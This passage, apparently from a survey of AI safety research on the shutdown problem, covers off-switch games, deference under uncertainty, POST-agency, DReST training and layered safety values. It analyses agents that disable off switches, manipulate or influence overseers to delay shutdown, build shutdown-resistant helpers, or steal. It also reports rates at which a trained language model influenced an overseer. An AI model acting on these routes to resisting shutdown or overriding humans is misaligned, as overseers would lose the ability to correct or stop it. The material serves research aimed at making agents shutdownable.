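Suppose the human gives the wrong answer with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

0.8 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.2 × e × (−20) = 8 − 12e

Acting is still worth 4, so the robot waits only while e is below one third. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that the robot should sometimes stop waiting. Their example is a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to give the toddler a big red off switch.

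People usually make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this with a human who allows an action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means a less reliable human. With β at 10, the human in the example allows the good action 73% of the time and the bad one 12% of the time. Waiting is worth about 5.4, so the robot waits. With β at 20, the human allows them 62% and 27% of the time, and waiting is worth about 3.9, so the robot acts.

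If the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to wait is

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · Pr(C)

Here π′(U) is how fast the human's approval rises as the action gets better, and C is the event that the human overrules what the robot would have done alone. The subtracted term is what the robot would lose if the human overruled it at random. A confident robot, with a large μ and a small σ², will wait only for a very discerning human. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

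*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) extends the interaction over many rounds. In each round the human orders an action, and the robot can follow the order or do something else. The robot uses all the orders so far to estimate what the human cares about, then takes the best action according to that estimate. The paper proves that an ideal robot of this kind always does at least as well for the human as a robot that obeys every order. The two do equally well only if the human's orders are always the best ones.

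In simulations, the robot became less obedient as it learned the human's preferences, until it followed only the orders that were optimal. A less rational human eventually gained more from the robot's disobedience, but the robot took longer to learn that human's preferences.

### When the agent has learned all it can

This decline in obedience is the basis of the best-known objection to relying on uncertainty. If the robot assigns probability g to the action in the example being good, it prefers waiting to acting only while the human's error rate is below 2(1 − g)/(2 − g).

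| Robot's probability that the action is good | Error rate above which it stops waiting |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 33% |
| 0.9 | 18% |
| 0.99 | 2% |
| 0.999 | 0.2% |

Arbital calls the limiting case the problem of fully updated deference. The argument goes as follows:

1. The robot defers because the human's decision tells it something about U.
2. It can also learn about U in other ways, such as by watching what people choose. A planner with a good world model may be able to predict the human's answer without asking.
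3. Once it has learned everything it can, the human's decision adds nothing. The robot may still be unsure about U, but it has no way to become less unsure.
4. An agent that can't reduce its uncertainty about its utility function behaves exactly like one that is certain of the average. (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that this is a well-known result for standard models of sequential decisions.)
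5. The robot therefore acts on a fixed utility function again, and it disables its button whenever p(V − W) exceeds c.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that if the robot has other sources of information, it might disable its off switch first, then learn from those sources and decide whether to act. Suppose that disabling the switch lowers the score by 1 and that the other sources would reveal U exactly. This plan is worth 8 − 1 = 7, which is better than waiting when the human's error rate is above one in twelve.

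One reply is that ignoring orders does no harm if the robot's estimate settles on what the human really values, because the only orders it then ignores are ones that would have left the human worse off, as Milli and colleagues prove. But an off switch is mainly for cases where something has gone wrong, and a robot that has settled on the wrong values will be just as unwilling to wait. The objection therefore matters most when the robot's set of possible values leaves out the true ones, because further learning then can't lead it to them.

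Another reply is that even a robot certain of its goal has a reason to defer to a human if it expects the human to catch its mistakes, for instance because the human knows facts the robot doesn't. That reason weakens as the robot learns more.

### Mistakes outside the agent's uncertainty

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, by Ryan Carey, shows how a single wrong sign can remove a robot's incentive to defer to a human. The robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is either 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. The human knows which value θ has, and the robot considers them equally likely. But there is a 10% chance that the programmers typed the minus sign as a plus, in which case the robot values the risky action at 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54.

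A robot with this error takes the risky action regardless of what the human orders because both values are higher than 1. In half of these cases θ is 1, so 5% of all runs end in a loss of 50. Even if every other run earned 2, the average would be 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 50 = −0.6.

Letting the human tell the robot to shut down doesn't help. The instruction may well tell the robot something about θ, but the robot thinks the risky action is worth at least 2 for either value of θ, and being off is worth 0, so it still prefers the risky action. Nothing the human does can make it consider that its formula might be wrong.

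Carey then makes the robot's program force a shutdown whenever the human gives the instruction. The human can now order the safe action and shut the robot down if it heads for the risky one, which gives an average of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. But if another route leads to the risky outcome without passing the button, the faulty robot takes that route and the average is negative again.

Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on a small module that programmers can check thoroughly, instead of on the robot's whole prior and reward function being correct. The robot should have no reason to remove the module and some small reason to keep it. This requirement brings back the original shutdown problem, so uncertainty about values can supplement designs such as utility indifference but can't replace them.

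A less obvious error is to leave something the human cares about out of the robot's model. Milli and colleagues found that a robot with such a model obeyed less than it should, and could do worse than one that obeyed every order. A robot whose model included irrelevant extra features erred towards obedience and still did better than the fully obedient one. They therefore recommend giving robots models with too many features rather than too few.

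They also propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders whatever it thinks of them. For each one, it infers preferences from that order alone and checks whether they would lead it to take the same action. If they often wouldn't, its model is probably missing a feature, so it keeps obeying. In simulations, this robot did better than one without the test when features were missing, and equally well when none were.

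Carey describes a robot that would pass this test and still be dangerous. It can't distinguish a good action from a bad one and records both as the same action. The human orders the good one every time, so by the robot's records, it has predicted every order correctly. It then starts acting on its own judgement and takes the bad action every time. If the good action was shutting down, the robot will ignore every later shutdown instruction.

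### Private knowledge on both sides

In the off-switch game, the human knows everything the robot knows. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) let the human and the robot each know something the other doesn't. They find that the robot may then bypass a perfectly rational human even though both want exactly the same thing.

In one example, a human wants to delete some files. The human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the AI knows which version the deletion program was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the program is worth 0.

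| | Program written for 1.0 | Program written for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the AI always asks, the human does best to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average of 1. They do better if the AI runs the older program without asking and asks only about the newer one, for an average of (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The AI asks when a mistake would crash the computer, but not when the worst outcome is mild.

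Garber and colleagues prove that an AI can always defer without any loss if the human knows everything it knows, and that it never needs to defer if it knows everything the human knows. The second result is a formal counterpart of the fully-updated-deference argument. In the original game, the human's only private knowledge is their own preferences, so an AI that has worked those out has nothing left to learn from the human.

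Between these extremes, giving the human more information can make the AI defer less. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the AI always asks if the human can see only the first digit. If the human can see the whole number, the AI asks about one kind of program and runs the other without asking, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3. Better communication can also reduce deference. An AI that can tell the human everything it has seen can always defer, but if it can send only a few different messages, allowing it one more can change it from always asking to hardly ever asking.

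The human gains on average in each of these examples, so an AI that doesn't defer isn't necessarily unsafe. Garber and colleagues respond that a payoff function may leave out part of what the human wants, so an AI that avoids shutdown to raise the payoff could still do harm. They don't know how common such cases are in practice.

### Learning from people without deferring to them

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their theorem to a 1967 result in decision theory by the statistician I. J. Good. Good proved that, under certain assumptions, an agent never expects to do worse by getting free information before it decides. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) argues that this comparison fails in two ways.

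An agent may not want the information. Good's result assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs correctly. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case can prefer not to know, because evidence might mislead it. An agent that gives some probability to updating wrongly can also prefer not to know, and a machine could reasonably doubt its own updating because exact updating is computationally intractable for complex problems.

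An agent that does want the information may still refuse to be bound by it. Neth adapts an example from Stuart Russell in which an assistant is thinking of booking an expensive hotel. The assistant believes that the booking is worth somewhere between −10 and 90 to its user, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average. If the user always answers correctly, asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. If the answer is wrong with probability ε, asking is worth

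0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 + 0.1 × ε × (−5) = 40.5 − 41ε

The assistant therefore books without asking once ε is above about 1.2%. At 2%, deferring to the user's answer is worth 39.7, while hearing the answer and then choosing freely is worth 40, because the assistant would book the hotel whatever the user said. It would accept hearing the answer but would not commit to following it. In the off-switch game with a perfectly reliable human, the two options are always worth the same.

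Neth answers two objections. The first is that such failures will be rare. Neth replies that a single failure could be irreversible, and that people often send misleading signals about what they want, sometimes even to themselves. The second is that an agent ought to overrule an unreliable person. Neth agrees that this is rational given the agent's prior, but the off-switch game was appealing because designers wouldn't have to specify human values correctly in advance. If deference depends on the prior, they have to specify the prior correctly instead, which is presumably just as hard.

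In the hotel example, if the assistant's prior is accurate, the user loses at most half a point on average when it books without asking, even if the user's answers are perfectly reliable. That is a small loss, but it could be large if the prior is wrong, as in Carey's example. Neth's more general point is that for any error rate above zero, some prior is confident enough to make the agent stop deferring. It is therefore hard to prove that a real AI will defer, because the strong assumptions that make a proof possible may not hold for real systems, and weaker ones don't support much of a guarantee.

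In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) avoid part of this dilemma by treating the assumptions as requirements for the designer to meet. At each step, an AI chooses whether to act or ask, and a human chooses whether to trust it or check its work. Overman and Bayati prove that if the rewards meet two conditions, the AI can't gain by acting instead of asking when doing so would leave the human worse off. The simplest way to meet the conditions is to give the AI and the human the same reward, which makes the guarantee almost automatic. The designer then has to list the unsafe actions, and the AI has no reason to ask before taking one that isn't on the list.

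### Shutdown instructability

All these results are about what an agent has reason to do. Carey and Everitt instead define what it would have to do for the human to stay in control, whatever its motives. Their model of a shutdown problem is a chain of causes:

D₁ → H → D₂ → S → U

As in the definition of obedience, H is the person's request and S is the shutdown itself. The agent's first decision, D₁, can affect the request, D₂ is its response, and U is the value of the result to the person. Separating D₂ from S allows for an agent that tries to stop but can't, perhaps because it has built machines that ignore the request, and for a person who shuts the agent down whatever it decides. Unlike the off-switch game, the model doesn't require the person to be even approximately rational.

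An agent is shutdown instructable if it is obedient and cautious and keeps the person vigilant, in the senses defined earlier. Carey and Everitt don't separately ban manipulation. The vigilance condition stops the agent from avoiding a necessary shutdown by threatening or deceiving the person, or by hiding information from them. But it would allow an agent to cure cancer while manipulating the person into giving it more computing power, since the person would still be better off with the agent running.

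They compare this with shutdown alignment, which requires the agent to shut down whenever the person would be better off if it did, whether or not they ask. Combined with caution, shutdown alignment also guarantees an expected value of at least 0. It doesn't need constant supervision, but it gives the person less control. A chatbot could manipulate its user into always asking for the opposite of what they want, and then do the opposite of what they ask. It would shut down at the right times, but if the user came to care only about being obeyed, it would go on disobeying.

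This chatbot lacks non-obstruction. An agent is non-obstructive if the person would still do at least as well as if the agent had shut down, even if their values changed and their requests changed with them. Carey and Everitt prove that an agent is obedient and keeps the person vigilant if and only if it is non-obstructive under every such change that leaves the person vigilant.

They then work out when four methods produce agents with these properties. One of them, causal indifference, adds together the agent's normal score if no request is made from outside, do(H = 1), and its shutdown score if a request is made, do(H = 0).

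| Method | What it achieves | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference | Obeys the requests that occur, with vigilance and caution | Planning as if no request will come keeps the person vigilant and leaves the agent able to stop; shutdown never harms the person |
| Causal indifference | Full shutdown instructability | Planning without regard to its influence on the request keeps the person vigilant and the agent cautious; an obedient plan exists |
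| CIRL | Shutdown alignment | The agent knows the person's values and everything they have observed, and can control its own shutdown; the person never asks unnecessarily |
| Constrained optimisation | Full shutdown instructability | The designer can specify vigilance and caution; a plan that meets all the constraints exists |

The vigilance condition is hard to meet under both kinds of indifference. Carey and Everitt describe an agent whose normal goal rewards it for manipulating the person. Under either kind, the agent obeys every request but manipulates the person into not making some requests they should make. The person's expected value is −1/4, so they would do better if the agent always shut down.

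Uncertainty can make a shutdown-aligned CIRL agent obedient. Suppose a cautious, shutdown-aligned agent can control its own shutdown and doesn't always shut down. If it can never rule out that a person who asks for shutdown would be better off if it complied, it has to obey the requests that occur. But the guarantee that a CIRL agent is shutdown aligned assumes that it knows the person's values by the time it decides. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that these conditions hold only in restricted circumstances.

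They also give an example in which a CIRL agent does badly because it is wrong about how people react to manipulation. A person wants one of three things, each equally likely, and says which. The agent can gain a little by manipulating them before they answer. Manipulation shifts their answer to the next option on the list in one model of the person and has no effect in the other. The agent manipulates the person, then corrects their answer according to the model it thinks more likely. If that model is right, the expected value is above 2/3, but if the other is right, it is −2/3, which is worse than shutting down. An agent that does what the person asks without manipulating them gets 2/3 in either case.

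## Preferences that do not reduce to one score

Most of the agents discussed so far rank outcomes on a single scale. Even the robot that is unsure of its operator's values gives each action one number, by averaging over what those values might be. Two of Thornley's three theorems about interference with the button also rely on such a ranking, because they assume complete preferences, meaning that the agent ranks every pair of options. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) drops that assumption and proposes training agents to have no preference about when they shut down, however good or bad the alternatives are.

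### A gap is different from indifference

Thornley defines preference by behaviour. For example, you prefer pistachio ice cream to mint if you always pick pistachio when offered the two, and you lack a preference if you pick at random.

Someone who lacks a preference between two options may be indifferent or may have a preferential gap, and a small improvement to one option distinguishes the two cases. Suppose someone has no preference between mint and pistachio ice cream, and the shop adds chocolate chips to the mint, which they always prefer to plain mint. If they were indifferent, they will now pick the mint with chips over pistachio every time. If they have a preferential gap, they may still pick between those two at random. Preferences with such a gap are incomplete, and no single score can represent them, because pistachio would need the same score as both kinds of mint, while mint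 with chips would need a higher score than plain mint.

Most people's preferential gaps close if one option improves or worsens enough. Thornley, for example, would choose pistachio over mint if the mint had raisins in it. The agent in the proposal has gaps that remain however much either option improves or worsens.

### Comparing only runs of the same length

Thornley calls the proposed condition Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. The length of a trajectory is the number of steps before the agent shuts down. A POST-agent has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length, but none between trajectories of different lengths. If it wants paperclips, it prefers a three-step trajectory that makes 50 to a three-step trajectory that makes 40. It chooses at random between either of these and a four-step trajectory that makes a million.

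Such an agent might seem likely to resist shutdown at random. Thornley argues that it won't, because in the wider world no action settles how long the agent will run. Actions only change the probabilities of different lengths. The argument has five steps:

1. Whatever a competent agent does, it leaves some probability for every length it might run. If it gave early shutdown a probability of exactly 0, no evidence could change its mind. It would even accept a bet that cost it everything if early shutdown came and paid nothing otherwise.
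2. POST covers single trajectories. Three further conditions extend it to lotteries, one of them being that the agent's preferences never go round in a circle. The agent then has preferences only between lotteries with the same possible lengths.
3. A competent agent won't pay to shift probability between things it has no preference between. If a shop picks your ice cream by spinning a wheel, and you have no preference between the flavours, you won't bribe the seller to bias the wheel.
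4. So the agent won't pay to make one length more likely than another. Thornley calls this neutrality. More exactly, if option A is at least as good as option B for every possible length, and better for at least one, the agent always chooses A.
5. Resisting shutdown uses time, energy or computing power that the agent could have spent on its goal. There is nearly always a way of leaving the button alone that is better for some length and no worse for any, and the agent prefers that.

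In the running example, suppose that pressing the button ends the run early, and that disabling the button reduces the probability of a press from 0.2 to 0.01. Disabling it lowers the score by 1 whether the run ends early or continues to full length.

| Action | Value if the run ends early | Value if it reaches the end | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 0 (probability 0.2) | 10 (probability 0.8) | 8 |
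| Disable it | −1 (probability 0.01) | 9 (probability 0.99) | 8.9 |

An agent that maximises expected utility disables the button. A neutral agent compares the two actions separately for each run length. It leaves the button alone, because doing so scores 0 rather than −1 if the run ends early and 10 rather than 9 if it doesn't. This depends on a small chance of a press remaining after the button is disabled. If disabling the button removed that chance completely, the two actions would no longer have the same possible run lengths, and the agent would choose between them at random.

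The argument holds whatever the agent wants from a run, even if its designers gave it the wrong goal, as long as the agent doesn't value resisting shutdown for its own sake.

### Expected utility with fixed weights

Neutrality alone doesn't make an agent useful. Suppose one action earns the user $1 now and nothing later, while another earns nothing now and $3 at the next step if the agent is still running. The first action is better only if the agent shuts down before the next step, so neutrality doesn't determine which one the agent should choose.

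Thornley therefore adds further conditions. Among options of any one length, the agent maximises expected utility. Its preferences are transitive, and it satisfies a weak rule about mixing lotteries. Together with neutrality, these conditions imply what Thornley calls Neutrality+. The agent chooses the option X with the highest

Σₗ uₗ(X)

where uₗ(X) is the expected utility of X given that the run has length l. An ordinary agent maximises Σₗ p(l; X) · uₗ(X), which also contains the probability of each length. In the example, investing scores 0 + 3 = 3 and taking the dollar scores 1 + 1 = 2, so the agent invests.

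The designer can set the weight of a gain in a short run relative to a gain in a long one by training the agent to be indifferent between chosen pairs of lotteries. With weights of 0.2 for the short run and 0.8 for the long one, leaving the button alone scores 8 in the running example and disabling it scores 7. The agent behaves as though it were certain that it couldn't affect the length of its run, but it can still have accurate beliefs about whether it can.

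That is better than planning as if nobody will ever press the button. Agents that ignored that possibility signed the contract that paid 1 point for finishing the task and took away 10 for not finishing. With the weights above, a neutral agent scores the contract at −1.2 and refuses. But the weights don't change with the evidence. If the operator started pressing the button nine times in ten, the agent would still use 0.2 and 0.8, and would accept contracts that made sense only at the old odds.

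### Reckless choices and other exceptions

Ignoring the probability of shutdown can make an agent reckless. In one of Thornley's examples, an agent can earn its user $1 legally or steal $2. Stealing raises the chance of early shutdown from 1% to 99%, and an early shutdown forfeits a later $100. The user therefore gets $100 on average if the agent works and $3 if it steals. But the agent steals, because stealing yields $1 more than working whether or not shutdown comes early. Thornley replies that the agent will then let people shut it down, and that they can retrain it to care about theft. This works for a $2 theft, but less well if the agent's first offence does irreversible harm.

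Neutrality applies only to shutdown, which a designer can define as receiving a particular signal. A robot hit by a car has received no signal, so the accident doesn't count as shortening its run, and the robot can still spend time waiting for a gap in the traffic. But if an operator cuts the power without sending the signal, the agent treats this as another accident and may use time or resources to prevent it.

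A neutral agent also has no special reason to build helpers that people can shut down. Thornley expects it to make helpers by copying itself, which is easier than training something new, and the copies would be neutral too. However, if a helper without a shutdown button took slightly fewer resources to build, no matter how long the agent ran before being shut down, the agent would favour building that one.

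The agent can still manage the news, as an agent with utility indifference does. Suppose it is about to see a coin land. If the coin lands heads, the agent will earn nothing more. If it lands tails, the agent could earn another $3, but its operator will probably shut it down first. Before the coin lands, the agent can build a robot that will resist this shutdown. With the robot, more of the long runs include the $3, so the average value of a long run rises from $2.50 to $3.33, while a short run is still worth $2. The agent builds the robot if it is free, but not if it costs $1. If the agent gives the two lengths equal weight, it would pay up to about 42 cents.

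Thornley expects this to cause little trouble in practice. The agent has to commit in advance, because once the coin has landed, resisting again has only drawbacks for the agent. The easiest way to commit will also tend to be one that people notice, since the agent won't put extra effort into hiding it. These replies depend on commitments being difficult to make or visible, but an agent that can write software may be able to commit easily and without being noticed.

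### Training agents to choose at random

Ordinary training tends to produce an agent that always takes the same action in the same situation. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, designed a reward that encourages random choice between lengths. They call it Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories, or DReST. The agent plays the same gridworld many times in a row, and a run earns less if the agent has often chosen that length before. It can't remember the earlier rounds, so it can't simply alternate. The reward for collecting a coin of value c in round i is

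λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) · c/m

where λ is a constant between 0 and 1, N is the number of earlier rounds in which the agent chose the same length, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the highest total value of coins it could collect in a run of that length. With λ at 0.9 and two lengths, suppose the agent chose the long run in the first two rounds. In the third round, its reward is multiplied by 0.9 if it chooses the long run again, and by about 1.11 if it chooses the short one.

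Two measures, usefulness and neutrality, describe the agent's behavior. Usefulness is the share of available coins the agent collects, given the length it chose. Neutrality is the entropy of its choice of length, −Σ p · log₂ p. With two lengths, neutrality is 0 if the agent always chooses the same one and 1 if it chooses each half the time. Thornley and colleagues prove that any policy that maximizes DReST reward also maximizes both measures.

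In their main gridworld, a run lasts four steps unless the agent crosses a delay button, which adds four more. The best coin within reach is worth 2 in a short run and 3 in a long one. After 131,072 rounds, agents with an ordinary reward pressed the button almost every time, while DReST agents pressed it about half the time. Both kinds of agent learned, at about the same speed, to collect the best coin available for the length they chose. The method also still worked with a poor estimate of m. When the researchers left m out, neutrality stayed above 0.5 even if the coin for one length was worth ten times the coin for the other.

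Those agents learned each gridworld separately, so the experiment couldn't show whether they would behave the same way in a new one. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks on 976 gridworlds for 100 million steps, using two standard learning algorithms, PPO and A2C. They then tested the agents on 200 gridworlds with unfamiliar layouts. They also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on 400 written descriptions of a gridworld, each with five possible courses of action, and tested it on 1,000 questions with larger coin values than those in training.

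| Agent | Usefulness with ordinary reward | Usefulness with DReST | Neutrality with DReST |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.667 | 0.742 | 0.747 |
| A2C | 0.635 | 0.742 | 0.769 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.966 |

With the ordinary reward, neutrality was 0 in every case. DReST also improved usefulness on the test gridworlds, which Cullen and colleagues had not expected. They suggest that random choice keeps an agent from overfitting its training set. The PPO results are consistent with that, since the ordinary agent scored higher on the training gridworlds, with 0.947 against 0.886 for the DReST agent. The language model took longer to reach full usefulness with DReST than with the ordinary reward.

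### From random choice to leaving the overseer alone

These scores measure POST, which is only the first step of the argument. Cullen and colleagues also ran a small test of what is supposed to follow from POST, giving the language models 100 questions in which they could influence a human overseer to delay shutdown. In one example, leaving the overseer alone meant a 90% chance of an early shutdown with 21 coins and a 10% chance of a late one with 46. Influencing the overseer meant a 25% chance of an early shutdown with 8 coins and a 75% chance of a late one with 30. Influence yields slightly more coins on average, 24.5 compared with 23.5, but fewer coins whether shutdown is early or late.

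The model with the ordinary reward influenced the overseer 91% of the time, and the DReST model did so 47% of the time. That is a large drop, but a neutral agent would never influence the overseer. The DReST model's rate is close to 50%, so it may have learned to pick at random whenever a question offers an earlier and a later shutdown, without learning to compare the options length by length. If so, it has POST in the training setting but lacks the neutrality that is meant to stop it from interfering with the shutdown button. Cullen and colleagues plan to test this step more thoroughly.

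It is also uncertain whether developers can instil POST more reliably than they can instil good goals. POST helps only if they can, because Thornley intends it as a backstop for agents whose goals have turned out wrong. They may be able to, since the length of a run is easy to observe and reward correctly, and the condition is simple, but Cullen and colleagues have yet to test this hypothesis. Their tasks also offered two clearly separate run lengths. An agent that works for hours on a computer has many possible stopping times, and its developers would have to estimate the best it could do by each one.

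### Runs that are worth extending

Thorstad objects that the usefulness score does not show what these agents lose. In Thorstad's example, a run lasts two steps, and pressing a delay button adds three more, which lets the agent collect two coins instead of one. An ordinary agent presses the button. A DReST agent presses it only half the time but gets the same usefulness score, because each run is compared only with other runs of the same length. The DReST agent would still press the button only half the time if the extra steps let it collect a thousand coins.

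Thorstad compares the agent's reasoning to a bad argument for tax evasion: whether or not you go to jail, you will be richer if you haven't paid, so you shouldn't pay. The argument leaves out that paying makes jail less likely. Thornley discusses a similar case and replies that such reasoning fails for people because they would rather pay and stay free than keep the money and go to jail. A POST-agent has no preference between the corresponding outcomes, so it isn't making a mistake about its own goals. This reply defends the agent's rationality, but the agent's user does have a preference between a long run with a thousand coins and a short run with one.

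The thousand-coin example overstates the problem in one respect. The agent chooses at random because it controls the length exactly, which Thornley doesn't expect in deployment. Some loss is also unavoidable for any agent that accepts shutdown. In the running example with a 0.01 chance of a press after disabling, any agent that leaves the button alone gives up 0.9 points. The theft example is better evidence for Thorstad's criticism, because the agent loses $97 on average by provoking a shutdown that nobody wanted.

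Thorstad argues more broadly that developers shouldn't accept such a drawback without good evidence that agents would otherwise resist shutdown when it matters. The drawback of neutrality would be small for an agent that does routine work and seldom affects its own chance of shutdown, but much larger for one whose main value lies in staying available.

### Preferences that fill in over time

An agent might not keep the gaps in its preferences, because they can lead it to make trades that leave it worse off. Suppose it has a long run worth 10 and can swap it for a short run. It has no preference between the two, so it may accept. It may then swap the short run for a long run worth 9, for the same reason. It has now traded a long run worth 10 for one worth 9, which is worse by its own ranking.

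A simple protection is for the agent never to accept an option worse than one it has already turned down. After the first swap, the agent refuses the long run worth 9 and keeps the short run every time, as though it preferred the short run. This effect, in which earlier choices restrict later ones, is called trammelling. The worry is that after enough choices the agent will behave as if its preferences were complete.

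Wentworth and Lorell argue in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) that an agent that looks ahead has a positive reason to fill the gaps in its preferences. In a version of their argument about the length of a run, half the time the agent has a long run worth 9 and can swap it for a short run. The other half, it has the short run and can swap it for a long run worth 10.

- If it keeps what it has whenever it lacks a preference, it gets the long run worth 9 half the time and the short run half the time.
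- If it commits to making both swaps, it gets the short run half the time and the long run worth 10 half the time.

Committing leaves the chance of a short run the same but makes the long run better, so the agent commits. It now acts as if it ranked the short run between the two long ones, which is a preference between runs of different lengths.

Thornley's reply to the first problem is that an agent can make a plan and stick to it. The agent can choose at random between plans that end in the short run and plans that end in the long run worth 10, and never consider a plan that ends in the long run worth 9. Some philosophers think it is irrational to let past plans bind present choices, but a designer only needs an agent that can stick to its plans.

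This reply doesn't fully answer Wentworth and Lorell. Their agent doesn't make a long run more likely overall, so its commitment is compatible with neutrality. But it decides in advance to be off when running would be worth less and to stay on when running would be worth more. That is another case of managing the news, so the reply is only as good as Thornley's reply to that problem. Thornley also acknowledges that neutral agents can prefer X to Y but reverse this when each is mixed with the same third option. Someone could exploit such reversals to take value from the agent, which might give it a reason to rewrite its preferences, possibly into ones that favour resisting shutdown. Thornley expects rewriting to be difficult and take substantial resources, and the least demanding method to be easy to notice.

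### Ranking obedience above the task

A designer can also keep a full ranking but stop the agent from trading obedience for task reward. Nayebi's impossibility result for a single reward motivates the design in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, which has five separate terms in order of priority:

1. Deference: the agent waits for a person's approval before acting.
2. Switch access: it doesn't change the chance that the off switch will work.
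3. Truthfulness: everything it tells people is true.
4. Low impact: it leaves a range of other goals about as achievable as before, using a version of attainable utility preservation based on the agent's beliefs.
5. Task reward.

The agent adds the terms together with weights α₁ to α₅, each smaller than the one before. The total is still a single number, but the weights are far enough apart that the task can't outweigh the safety terms. For deference, the condition is

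2α₁ > 2α₃ + α₄ + 2Bα₅

where B is the largest size the task reward can have, positive or negative. Waiting scores +1 for deference and acting without approval scores −1, so an agent that stops waiting loses 2α₁. The right side is the most it could gain in return from truthfulness, low impact and the task. If B is 10 and those three terms have weights of 42, 41 and 1, α₁ has to be above 72.5. With α₁ at 73, disabling the button in the running example gains 1 point on the task and loses 146 on deference.

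Nayebi proves that, in a one-round off-switch game, an agent with suitable weights waits for approval, preserves the switch, tells the truth and avoids irreversible actions. Unlike in the original game, human mistakes don't change this, because the agent gets points for waiting regardless of how good the person's judgement is. That also means obedience doesn't guarantee a good result. The person benefits only if they press the button whenever they should and being off isn't harmful in itself. The agent also seeks approval for every action, which would take up a lot of a person's time.

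### How much error the guarantee allows

In practice, developers would have to train a system to estimate each term, and the estimates would contain errors. Nayebi proves that the probability of a failure in one round is at most

(1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃) · (ε_plan + 4ε_model)

The three Δs are the margins by which the weights satisfy their conditions. ε_plan is how far the agent's plan falls short of the best one, and ε_model is the largest error in its estimated total. If every margin is 20 and both errors are 0.1, the probability is at most 0.15 × 0.5, or 7.5%.

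This bound requires a limit on the error in every possible situation, so it doesn't cover a system that is accurate on average but badly wrong in a few unusual cases. Larger weights don't necessarily help. If a designer multiplies every weight by ten, the margins become ten times larger, but so does the effect of an error in any term, including the deference term.

The guarantee for many rounds is much weaker. It requires every margin to exceed 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor per step and M is α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅. One of the margins is smaller than α₄, and M is larger than 4α₄, so the condition can hold only if γ is below 1/9. Such an agent values a reward one step away at less than a ninth of the same reward now. In the running example, even an ordinary planner with that discount would leave its button alone if the payoff were one step away.

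The error bound also grows with the number of rounds. With γ at 0.1 and ten rounds, it multiplies the combined error by about 1.1 billion, so it is useful only if that error is tiny. The theorem shows that the five terms can work together over several rounds but gives little assurance about an agent that plans far ahead.

Nayebi requires every agent that the system creates to inherit the same five terms. Someone could still alter one of these agents afterwards, and Nayebi proves that no procedure can determine, for every altered agent and every environment, whether the agent will ever break the rules. Checking whether it breaks them within a limited number of steps is feasible.

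### Values with no common scale

Nayebi's weights work only because the task reward has a known limit. Without that limit, some task would eventually be valuable enough to justify disobedience. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that a safe agent needs all three properties named in the title. Non-Archimedean utilities have no common scale, so no amount of a lower-ranked good can make up for any loss of a higher-ranked one. For example, an agent could compare plans first by how likely it is to obey a shutdown request under each, and consider the task only to break ties. It would then not tamper with its shutdown button, however valuable the task was.

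Uncertainty about what people value gives an agent a reason to take them into account, as in the off-switch game. Incomplete preferences let the agent leave options unranked when it doesn't know enough about those values to compare them.

Strict priority for obeying is awkward when the agent can't be certain that a plan will lead it to obey. Suppose one plan gives a 99.9999% chance of obeying and another gives 99.9998%. The agent has to take the first, even if that plan achieves almost nothing. Two plans will seldom have exactly the same chance, so the task might hardly ever affect the agent's choice. The agent could spend all its resources on checking that it can still shut down, a problem that Soares and colleagues raised about successors. Incomplete preferences might help if the agent left plans with such small differences unranked and chose between them by how well they do the task. But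 each choice could then slightly lower its chance of obeying, so the designer would also have to limit the total reduction over many choices.

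## Agents that predict actions, and tests of language models

The agents in the earlier sections choose by comparing the outcomes of their options. Another kind of agent uses a model trained on records of how other agents behaved. The model predicts what a successful agent would do next, and the agent does that. Whether such an agent disables its shutdown button depends partly on how often the recorded agents disabled theirs.

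### Choosing by prediction

A model trained on the games of chess grandmasters can play chess by making the move it predicts a grandmaster would make. The forum post *Predictive model agents are sort of corrigible* argues that agents built this way are not utility maximisers. Its main example is the decision transformer, a model trained on records that each begin with the total score the agent went on to achieve. A user writes a high score at the start, and the model predicts the actions that usually go with such a score.

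The probability that it picks action a is

P(a | success) = P(a) · P(success | a) / P(success)

Here P(a) is the prior probability of the action, meaning how often the recorded agents took it in that situation, and P(success | a) is how often they succeeded after taking it. A maximiser would rank actions by P(success | a) alone.

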